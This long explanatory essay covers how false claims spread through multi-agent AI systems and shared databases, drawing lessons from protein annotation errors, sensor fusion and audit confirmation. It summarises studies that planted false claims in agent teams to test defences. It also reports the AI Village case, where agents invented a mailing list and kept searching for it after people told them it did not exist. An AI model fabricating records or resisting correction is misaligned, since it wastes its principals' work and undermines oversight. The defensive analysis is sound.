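The researchers planted false claims to test the program on one framework of each network shape. They counted a run as protected if its final product did not contain the false claim.

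| Protection | Protected runs | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Program, cheapest mode | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Program, middle mode | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Program, strictest mode | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

In a separate comparison, teams with no protection used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run, but only 2% of their runs ended without the false claim. The protection mode that used the fewest tokens needed roughly three times as many as unprotected teams and took nearly four times as long. Going from the middle mode to the strictest nearly doubled the tokens and raised the share of runs that ended without the false claim by one percentage point.

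The often-quoted figure of "at least 89%" is the average share of runs that the lowest-overhead mode protected. That mode protected only 58% of runs in its worst combination of framework and false claim.

Blocking contradicted claims was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but let them through, only 3% of runs were protected, barely more than with no program, and each run still used about 35,000 tokens. This further supports stopping a doubtful action, as MemLineage does, over attaching a warning to it.

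The program has the same weakness as any check against existing records. If it had already confirmed Halden's old account number, it would have rejected the correct one.

### Handovers that nobody checks

Teams of agents can also spread errors that nobody planted. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) analyse how this happens when one company runs all the agents. They wrote it at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for Australia's industry department.

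A false entry can spread when one agent hands work to another in free text. An agent can phrase a mistake in many ways that look valid, and the next agent may fill any gaps with its own assumptions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a fixed form, the airport field would have been empty and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

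False entries also spread because each agent checks only its own part of the work, and nobody compares the final result with the original task. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents that planned, carried out and reviewed a task in turn. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents in a row using free-text handovers. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received any evidence to verify it with.

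When all five agents used the same model, 63% of claims still had their original meaning at the end. When each used a different model, only 31% did, and 59% of the pieces of information in the final summaries were unsupported additions. Most of the damage in the mixed chain came at the fourth agent, and the models always ran in the same order, so the result doesn't show that mixing models is harmful in general. Still, the last version of a claim may barely resemble the first, which can make it hard to trace.

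Cao and Dou then had the agents pass on each claim with separate fields for its source, evidence, support status and history. About 96% of claims now kept their meaning in both kinds of chain. The fields made the agents copy more accurately, which would preserve a false claim as faithfully as a true one. The agents also usually passed on the warning that a claim was unsupported, but Cao and Dou didn't test whether a later agent would act on it.

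### False consensus among agents that share a model

Companies sometimes have several agents answer a question and take the most common answer. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can produce false consensus. First, agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models often do. In one study the paper cites, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Second, models trained to be agreeable may give up a correct answer when other agents disagree, which makes the majority look stronger to the next agent.

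Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models to reduce the first problem. For the second, they suggest hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have responded, and changing the order in which they speak. These measures don't help much if every agent reads the same bad evidence. In one set of tests in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed of information accepted a rumour more than half the time. This happened both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material decided.

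But errors don't always take over a group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to some members of three-agent teams in which no agent was trying to deceive the others. They compared teams that debated a question with three agents that answered separately and then voted.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more readily than any other dissenting answer, but it disagreed with them more often and so had more chances to change their answers. Voting avoided this because the agents answered separately and the others outnumbered the misinformed one.

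When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate could do much better than voting alone, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote. Adding a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and did not significantly reduce it when the information was true.

These agents could use general knowledge to question the passage, which may explain why they resisted errors better than the agents Xie and colleagues tested. Three agents whose only source was Halden's profile couldn't discover the new account number by debating.

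### From messages to shared databases

Most of this evidence concerns messages that agents exchange during one task, but in a public experiment called AI Village, an error spread through a shared file. In 2025, four agents from three companies were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet instead created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

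The agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Reid and colleagues argue that the file made the invention look real to every agent that found it. They suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have shown that Sonnet had made the file itself. These models are now old, and the error only wasted time. Still, the case shows that agents can resist correction, and that using models from different companies doesn't necessarily stop an error.

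The network model applies fairly directly to databases, because a link means only that one agent's output enters another's context window. Several of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested already add each message to a shared history that later agents read, much like an append-only store.

Shared databases can also create loops that nobody planned. If Halden's four agents could all read and update the same profile, and each saw the others' changes, the spectral radius would rise from zero to three. This kind of contact may be more common than direct conversation. Reid and colleagues concluded from interviews with companies in mid-2026 that firms rarely design agents to work together, but that agents acting for different employees can come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code.

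The estimated rates are much less likely to carry over. An agent that searches a large database retrieves only a few records and may never see the false one, which would lower the transmission rate. But a record can outlast a conversation by years and reach agents that didn't exist when it was written. Replacing a wrong value in a shared field also corrects it for everyone who reads that field afterwards, which no single message can do. It doesn't change existing copies, such as Halden's digest.

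The survey *Always-On Agents* cites work in which planted content spread more readily between agents that shared a memory than between agents with separate ones. It also cites a study in which biased assessments saved with past work influenced later agents, with no safe level of contamination. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue, without an experiment, that an early error saved as an assumption can later be mistaken for corroboration.

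A company could measure how false entries spread in its own systems. The program that Xie and colleagues built can also search old message logs for where a claim entered and which agents repeated it. To do the same for a database, the company would need logs of what each agent read as well as what it wrote, like the task footprints that Mraz and colleagues propose.

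## What happened when protein databases copied machine annotations

Biologists have decades of experience with software that writes database entries and then uses them as evidence for new ones. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Public databases list their order in each protein, called its sequence, along with labels, called annotations, that describe what the protein does. Machines can read sequences quickly, but finding out what a protein does takes laboratory work, so since the 1990s most annotations have been written by software, none of which was a language model until recently.

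### How a label passes from protein to protein

The usual method is called annotation transfer:

1. The software compares a new protein's sequence with those already in the database.
2. If the closest match is similar enough, the software copies that protein's annotation to the new one.
3. The new protein enters the database, where it can become the closest match for the next.

Copying annotations between similar proteins often works, because similar proteins usually have a common ancestor and often do the same job. Brown and Sjölander (2006), in *Functional Classification Using Phylogenomic Inference*, list several ways it can fail. An organism may have two copies of an old gene, one of which has evolved a new function. Two proteins may match in only one section, or be such distant relatives that their functions have diverged. The existing annotation may also be wrong.

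Suppose each transfer is right 90% of the time and a wrong label never becomes right by accident. A label four transfers away from a laboratory experiment is then right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether it was transferred once or four times.

An agent would do something similar if it gave a new supplier Halden Packaging's payment terms because both companies sell boxes. Halden's own agents repeated a value about a single supplier, a simpler kind of copying, so protein error rates can't be used to estimate errors in vendor files. A protein's function also doesn't change the way a bank account can, so this history has little bearing on records that go out of date. But in both cases the writer takes its evidence from the database it writes to, and this has gone on in protein databases long enough to show the results.

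### Errors in 37 enzyme families

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues measured how many annotations were wrong in 37 families of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Laboratory work had established in detail how these families function, so they could serve as a gold standard for judging other entries.

The researchers then examined 7,255 entries that four databases had assigned to these families. They tested whether each sequence fitted both the superfamily (the broader group of related families) and the family itself, contained the amino acids needed for the reaction, and scored high enough against a statistical profile of the family. They counted an entry as misannotated if it failed any test. The tests correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins whose functions laboratories later established.

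The table shows average error rates for three of the six superfamilies in the databases that rely mainly on software.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |

In the worst superfamily, the average was over 60%. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators review every entry, it was zero or nearly zero for four of the six superfamilies. Curation doesn't explain all of this difference, because Swiss-Prot concentrates on well-studied proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly. But the difference is large enough to be good evidence for checking records before they enter a database.

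Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the GenBank NR entries by submission year. Almost none of the entries from 1993 were wrong, but about 40% of those from 2005 were. That figure covers one year's new entries in these families, not the whole database. Because new entries were wrong more often than older ones, the share of wrong entries was still growing, despite twelve years of better software and more data.

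About 85% of the errors were annotations that were more specific than the evidence supported. For instance, the evidence showed only which superfamily a protein belonged to, but the annotation named one exact reaction. The 37 families were probably harder than average to annotate, because each had close relatives that carry out different reactions. The researchers also ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely", so some of the errors they counted were annotations that the database had marked as uncertain.

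### Signs of copying

More errors don't necessarily mean more copying. Schnoes and colleagues couldn't trace the annotations in GenBank NR because it didn't record enough about where they came from, so they looked for indirect signs of copying. One protein was labelled "mandelate racemase", although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label. Over the years, clusters like this tended to form around a single early mistake.

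A faulty tool could also produce such a cluster without any copying between entries. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* (Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber, 2010) found that over a tenth of the models in Pfam, a widely used library for recognising parts of proteins, included segments that can look alike in unrelated proteins. In one case, a fungal protein appeared related to a group of bacterial proteins only because both had a signal peptide, a short section that directs where a protein is sent. Databases that used the same model could each make the same mistake independently.

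A spelling mistake is better evidence of copying, because different people are unlikely to make the same one by chance. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) reports 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Of these, 62 belonged to eight families of similar proteins, as we would expect if software had copied the label from one protein to the next. Six of the families came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened there.

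The misspelling was harmless, but Promponas and colleagues also traced a more serious error. A fungal entry from May 2010 appeared to describe a single protein that combined an enzyme called aconitase with a component of the cell nucleus. The researchers found no evidence that the aconitase part belonged there, and they attributed such cases mainly to mistakes in assembling the genome from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, the aconitase label spread to four new entries, even though their proteins resembled only the nuclear component.

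### Why evidence codes didn't solve the problem

The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do, attaches an evidence code to each annotation. These are some of the codes:

| Code | Basis for the annotation |
|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test |
| IMP | The effects of a mutation |
| TAS | A published statement that a reader can trace |
| ISS | Similarity to another sequence, as judged by a curator |
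| IEA | Software alone |

These codes, like origin labels in an agent's memory, help only if origin predicts accuracy, as it did in the Gene Ontology. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated that 49% of the annotations that curators based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of their other annotations.

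They had no gold standard, so they worked from how well the annotations of similar sequences agreed. They added random errors at known rates, measured how much the agreement fell, and estimated how high it would be if there were no errors at all. The existing error rate is then

(agreement without errors − actual agreement) ÷ (fall in agreement per unit of added error)

For annotations not based on similarity, this gives (0.882 − 0.758) ÷ 0.706 ≈ 18%. Estimating the error-free agreement another way gives 0.851 instead of 0.882, which lowers the result to 13%. Neither estimate is based on laboratory results, so the gap between the two kinds of annotation is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

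Even with good evidence codes, readers who rejected annotations based only on electronic evidence would have had few left to use. Brown and Sjölander analysed more than 300,000 UniProt proteins and found that, of those with an informative annotation, only 3% had experimental support and the other 97% relied on electronic evidence alone. They suspected that laboratories had studied many more of the proteins but that the results had never reached the databases.

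An evidence code also describes only the last step in a chain of annotations. ISS shows that a curator relied on a similar protein, but not whether that protein's label came from an experiment or from a third protein. Jones and colleagues wanted to measure how errors passed along such chains, but the database's links didn't identify which annotation each curator had used. They advised curators to follow the chain back to non-ISS evidence, and developers to stop the common practice of basing predictions on ISS annotations.

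Codes also can't restore the information that a name originally described only part of a protein. Pfam uses the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for sections found in many enzymes with different functions. Schnoes and colleagues found this name on individual proteins, without the word "domain" or any mention of Pfam. No enzyme in that superfamily carries out both reactions, but a reader would naturally assume from the name that the protein did.

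### How often human curators are wrong

Curators made all the annotations that Jones and colleagues studied, so human review doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their paper gives an even higher error rate for Swiss-Prot, 33% to 43%, which seems to contradict the near-zero rates that Schnoes and colleagues found there.

The figure comes from *Mining sequence annotation databanks for association patterns* (Artamonova, Frishman and colleagues, 2005), which measured the error rate only among exceptions to common patterns in Swiss-Prot. Each pattern held in at least 97% of the relevant entries, but not in all of them. For example, of 1,433 proteins labelled both "alternative splicing" and "transmembrane", 1,417 came from organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The other 16 came from viruses, so those exceptions were correct. Overall, about 43% of the exceptions involved an error. For patterns that linked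 two names for the same feature, about 33% of the exceptions that Swiss-Prot hadn't already corrected involved an error.

Both percentages therefore apply only to entries that already looked suspicious. Nobody can convert them into a rate for the whole database, partly because a single entry can break many patterns (one broke 409).

Most of the errors were also omissions. Of those the researchers confirmed by hand, only 14% were wrong labels, and the rest were missing ones. One entry lacked the label "transmembrane", although a standard program predicted with certainty that the protein crossed a membrane five times. Both sets of results can be right, because Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether the function in an entry was correct and wouldn't have counted a missing label as an error.

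Artamonova and colleagues ran the same test on PEDANT, a database that software annotates without human review. Of the exceptions they checked, 68% were errors, and about 70% of those errors were wrong labels, whereas curators' errors were mostly missing labels. Wrong labels are worse than missing ones in a database used to annotate further entries, because software can copy them.

The 33% to 43% figure is itself an example of provenance decay. Jones and colleagues cited the source correctly but left out that the figure applied only to entries that were exceptions to strong patterns. They then concluded that the Gene Ontology's estimated error rate of 28% to 30% compared well with Swiss-Prot's.

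### Finding and correcting copied errors

Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the GenBank NR entries they had found to be wrong, and 96% still had the same annotation. GenBank is an archive of what researchers submitted, so only the submitter can correct an entry. Even a correction at the source may not reach the copies. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) found the misspelling "Putaitve" still in 83 GenBank records and in 46 records in RefSeq, a related database.

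Goudey and colleagues propose treating the databases as one network, with links between similar proteins and between each annotation and its source. Software could then look for entries that don't fit with the ones they're linked to. In one of their examples, eight proteins have nearly identical sequences, but six are labeled as coming from a worm and two as human. The two human labels are probably wrong, but existing methods might miss them because they often look for much smaller minorities. However, like any check that relies on the majority, this one would flag the two correct entries if software had copied an error to the other six.

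Measuring how far an annotation is from experimental evidence avoids that problem. Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial enzymes with proteins that had experimentally confirmed functions. For 19% of the enzymes, about two million, the most similar confirmed protein with the same function had less than 35% of its sequence in common. This identifies which annotations to check first and which ones software shouldn't copy, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

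Correcting the copies requires a list of where each annotation went. Of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank, 73% had structured information about the source of an annotation. About a tenth of those cited a record that GenBank had since removed or merged with another. Some of the cited records were only duplicates, so the annotation may still be right, but a reader can't check it against the cited record. Goudey and colleagues conclude that tracing an annotation to its source is "near impossible", which seems too strong because most records have some of the necessary information. Passing on corrections is harder, because the sources are often in free text or lack a version number.

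They recommend recording each annotation's source and a confidence score in a standard format. They also suggest a database that discards submitted annotations and regularly generates new ones from the sequences. Outdated annotations would then disappear without anyone having to find them, as temporary guidance does in Anti-Persistence, but the new ones would be only as accurate as the software that generates them.

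### The position in 2026

UniProt, which includes Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, now has better safeguards against long chains of copying. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe a system of rules that annotates unstudied proteins only from experimentally verified ones. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026), users can trace each piece of information in an entry to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm.

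Language models have also begun to write entries. Bateman and colleagues report that ProtNLM, a model from Google, has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* explains that the model's developers trained part of it on the names already in UniProt, after cleaning them up. If a wrong name survived the cleaning, the model could give it to new proteins, and nobody could trace the error to a particular entry, because the model learned from millions of them. UniProt's curators are also testing whether language models can draft summaries of research papers for them.

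UniProt has been removing entries to reduce repetition. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 125.9 million that had left its main database during 2025. Of the 200 million still there in January 2026, UniProt had marked another 58.9 million for removal. A search should now return fewer near-identical entries that only seem to support each other. But UniProt mostly decides what to keep by choosing representative organisms, not by checking annotations, so a copied error stays if it is in an entry for an organism that UniProt kept.

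## What makes a confirmation independent

Even after a protein database removes near-identical entries, a reader has to work out whether the remaining ones support each other. An agent has the same problem whenever it finds a second record that agrees with the first. The second record is an independent confirmation only if it passes three tests:

- The source test: it doesn't derive from the first record, or from anything the first record was based on.
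- The author test: whoever wrote the first record didn't also produce or select the second.
- The error test: a mistake that made the first record wrong would be unlikely to make the second one wrong too.

Here is how some possible checks on Halden Packaging's account number, 4471, would do:

| Check | Different source? | Different author? | Errors not shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research agent rereads the old invoice | No | No | No |
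| A second agent reads the vendor profile | No | Yes | No |
| A different model reads the old invoice | No | Yes | Only some misreadings |
| The research agent picks out another old email from Halden | Yes | No | No, if the email is also out of date |
| An employee phones Halden on a number from the contract | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

A second agent that reads the profile fails the source test however careful it is, because the profile is the record in doubt.

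The author test matters because an agent can find real evidence and still choose it badly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs a security flaw and then writes tests that the repair passes. The tests are evidence, but the agent may have left out a case the repair doesn't cover.

The error test is the hardest of the three to apply. A company can often apply the other two using a record's lineage, but lineage doesn't show whether two checks tend to go wrong together. Even a simple program with no language model can share an agent's errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that a checker that reads the same records through the same connection as the agent inherits that connection's faults.

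### What ten checks are worth

Most checks are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Suppose n checks estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent checks has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checks:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

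For ten checks, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between checks is r, the effective number of independent checks can't exceed 1/r, however many a company adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand checks are worth less than two independent ones.

### Counting one source twice

An agent that ignores this can become far too confident. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

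Suppose the paying agent starts with even odds that 4471 is Halden's current account, and that finding the number in the profile has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the agent then counts the monthly digest as a second source with the same ratio, the odds become 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If the company lets agents pay without a phone call once they are 95% sure, the agent would release the payment because it treated a copy as new evidence. The correct ratio for the digest is 1, because its writer would have described the profile the same way whether the number was right or wrong.

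Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) found in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that telling agents to count each source only once can backfire. They gave four models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt included all the probabilities, so they could compare each model's answer with the exact correct one.

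How much three agreeing reports from one source are worth depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Correlation within the source | Value of three agreeing reports, in single reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

When the reports' errors were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in all 744 puzzles of this kind, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they discarded good evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports erred independently and more accurate when the reports were copies.

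The rule therefore works for Halden's digest, which is a copy, but not for every pair of records with the same name on them. A later phone call to Halden's accounts office can help confirm a signed letter from Halden, even though both come from Halden, because someone who forged the letter may not be able to answer the office phone.

### When a sensor's own estimate comes back

Engineers who connect sensors into networks have long dealt with double counting. *State Estimation* (2026) introduces the ordinary way to combine measurements with two thermometers that read 23 and 27 degrees. If they are equally good, the best estimate is the average, 25. If the first has a third of the second's error variance, it gets three times the weight, and the estimate is 24. When the errors are independent, combining two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ gives a variance of

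1 / (1/P₁ + 1/P₂)

This goes wrong if two sensors pass one estimate back and forth:

1. Sensor A makes a measurement with variance 1 and sends it to sensor B, which has no measurement of its own and stores A's.
2. B sends the estimate back. A treats it as new evidence, and its stated variance falls to 1/2.
3. A sends the result to B, which combines it with the copy it already has and gets 1/3.
4. Further exchanges give 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, and the stated variance keeps falling toward zero.

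Both sensors now report near certainty, although nobody has made a second measurement. The same could happen with Halden's file if the research agent read the digest, marked the profile "verified" based on it, and the next digest reported the verification.

Sensors can also double-count without a loop, for instance when they rely on the same map. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, sensors exchange only what each new measurement adds instead of their full estimates. For agents, this would mean passing on "Halden's accounts office gave this number by phone on 3 May" instead of "bank details confirmed".

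When nobody knows how two estimates are related, engineers can use covariance intersection. It gives the estimates weights ω and 1 − ω, which add up to one. For a single quantity, the combined variance P and estimate x are

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses an example with two estimates that each have variance 1. The ordinary formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is wrong if they are copies of the same estimate. Covariance intersection gives 1 whatever the weights, so agreement between the estimates doesn't count as extra precision.

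For a single quantity, this method never gives a smaller variance than that of the better estimate. It is more useful for several quantities. Suppose one sensor locates a robot with variance 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and another does the reverse. Weighting them equally gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. That is twice the 0.8 that independence would justify, but much lower than the 4 each sensor has in its weaker direction.

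*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that covariance intersection gives the best guaranteed bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. The guarantee holds only if each sensor's reported uncertainty is accurate, so the method can't correct an estimate that was overconfident from the start.

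An agent can weight the evidence for one of two bank account numbers in the same way, although it can't average the numbers themselves. If the weights add up to one, the profile and the digest together have a likelihood ratio of 9^ω × 9^(1−ω) = 9. An agent that can't tell whether the digest came from the profile should therefore stay at 9 to 1.

### How often different models make the same mistake

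Companies often ask a second language model to check the first one's work, assuming that different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

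Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so replacing both the writer and the checker with better models may make them less independent. The researchers also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

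Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of checks for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth

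9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

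Choosing models from different families barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Some of the shared error came from ambiguous items on which people also disagree, but on the 179 clearest items the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

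Two other studies got similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labelling for online shops, which is closer to a vendor file, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a larger panel on tasks like Kohli's.

| Panel | Task | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | Comparing sentences | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Labelling products | 2.6 |
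| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | Comparing sentences | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The product-labelling panel outperformed each of its members, so several models can be better than one, but they count for far fewer than 21 independent opinions.

Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one can improve a panel if the new model shares fewer errors with the other members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but made many of the same errors as other members, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. These changes raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A company choosing a checker should therefore consider how its errors differ from the writer's as well as how accurate it is.

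Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail differently. They used text compression to measure the similarity of 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, then compared the models' mistakes on ten families of tests. After a correction for chance, shared failures were 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar, but still more common than chance. Text similarity explained only a small part of the variation between pairs, so it can help narrow down the candidates but isn't enough to establish that a pair is independent.

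To see what a correlation like Kohli's would mean for checking records, suppose a writer and a checker are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong about the same record is

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

If the two models' errors are independent, both get the same record wrong 0.25% of the time, and the checker is right on 95% of the records the writer gets wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.39, both are wrong 2.1% of the time, and the checker is right on only 58% of the writer's errors. The checker still helps, but it misses more than eight times as many errors as a company assuming independence would expect. Nobody has established that 0.39 applies to vendor records, and the two reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify showed little sign of sharing errors. A company can measure the correlation on its own records if it knows the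 right answers. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but those models were wrong about a third of the time, and a company with rarer errors would need many more items.

Several models may be better at finding doubtful records than at deciding whether they are correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In Kohli's test, the majority was wrong on 37% of items where any model disagreed, about four times the rate when all nine agreed. A company could check disputed records against an outside source instead of letting the majority decide.

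The models had correct information in all these measurements, so the results don't include shared errors that come from reading the same outdated evidence, such as Halden's old invoice.

### How auditors confirm a fact

Auditors have detailed rules for this problem, because a company's books can agree with each other and still be wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether a customer owes the company €50,000 can write to the customer. The international standard for such letters is ISA 505. In the United States, the standard for audits of listed companies is *AS 2310*, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

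Both standards concern evidence that comes directly from an outside party. The PCAOB regards evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence found only inside the company. The customer keeps its own accounts, so a clerk's error in the company's books won't appear in them, and the company's managers can't edit them. The auditor should still consider whether the customer knows the answer and whether it has any reason to give a false one.

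Several of the rules protect the independence of the reply:

- The auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply directly. If the company could override the controls of a service that carries the messages, the auditor shouldn't use that service.
- A blank form, which asks for the balance without stating it, may give better evidence than a form that asks the customer to agree with a figure. The drawback is that fewer people may fill it in.
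- A reply from an unexpected address is a sign that somebody may have intercepted or altered it.
- An oral answer alone counts as no reply.

A request that asks the customer to reply only if they disagree is much weaker, because silence may just mean that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB doesn't accept such requests by themselves, but allows them alongside other work, for example when there are many small, similar items with a low risk of error. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets the United Kingdom's version of ISA 505, prohibits them.

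An auditor can't treat a missing reply as agreement. The PCAOB requires the auditor to follow up and, if that fails, to look for other evidence, such as later payments by the customer, shipping documents or a signed contract. India's version of ISA 505, as reproduced by TaxGuru, also requires alternative procedures for every missing reply, and further evidence whenever there is reason to doubt a reply. According to the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian version, an unreasonable request by managers not to contact someone may be a sign of fraud.

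### Confirming Halden's new account

An agent that receives an invoice with a new bank account faces much the same task as the auditor. It needs an answer from Halden through a channel the invoice's sender doesn't control. Phoning the number on the invoice isn't enough. A consultant told the Journal of Accountancy that some fraudsters now set up phone numbers answered by AI voice agents that sound like real staff.

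The company should therefore use contact details that it had before the change. A safe procedure would be:

1. Hold the payment.
2. Take a phone number from the signed contract or an earlier confirmed call. If the number comes from the vendor profile, check its history, because an agent may have updated it from the same message that announced the new account.
3. Ask Halden's accounts office which account to use, without reading out either number.
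4. Save the answer with the date, the number called, and the names of the caller and the person who answered. For a large payment, also ask for written confirmation through a contact that predates the change.
5. If nobody answers, try another old contact and keep the payment on hold.

A fraudster who had taken over a Halden employee's email could send a convincing invoice but probably couldn't answer a call to the office's old phone number. Halden's staff could still be dishonest or mistaken, but the call passes the source and author tests, and few likely errors would affect both the call and the invoice.

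An unanswered call leaves both numbers unconfirmed, so paying the account already on file is no safer than paying the new one.

### What to require before an agent acts

The PCAOB's rules call for more evidence as the risk of a serious misstatement rises. A company could likewise require more evidence for its agents' edits when a wrong record could do more harm.

| Harm if the record is wrong | CRM | Vendor file | Deployment metadata | Requirement before acting |
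|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to correct | Preferred delivery time | Contact person for routine questions | Description of a service | A recorded origin and date |
| Costly but recoverable | Agreed discount | Payment terms | Software version | A comparison with the contract or live system by something other than the agent that wrote the record |
| Serious or irreversible | Request to delete a customer's data | Bank account | Whether a database is a test or live system | Confirmation from outside the record, with the action blocked until it arrives |

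The evidence required should depend on the action as well as the field. An agent that uses a customer's email address to send a newsletter needs less evidence than one that uses it to reset a password.

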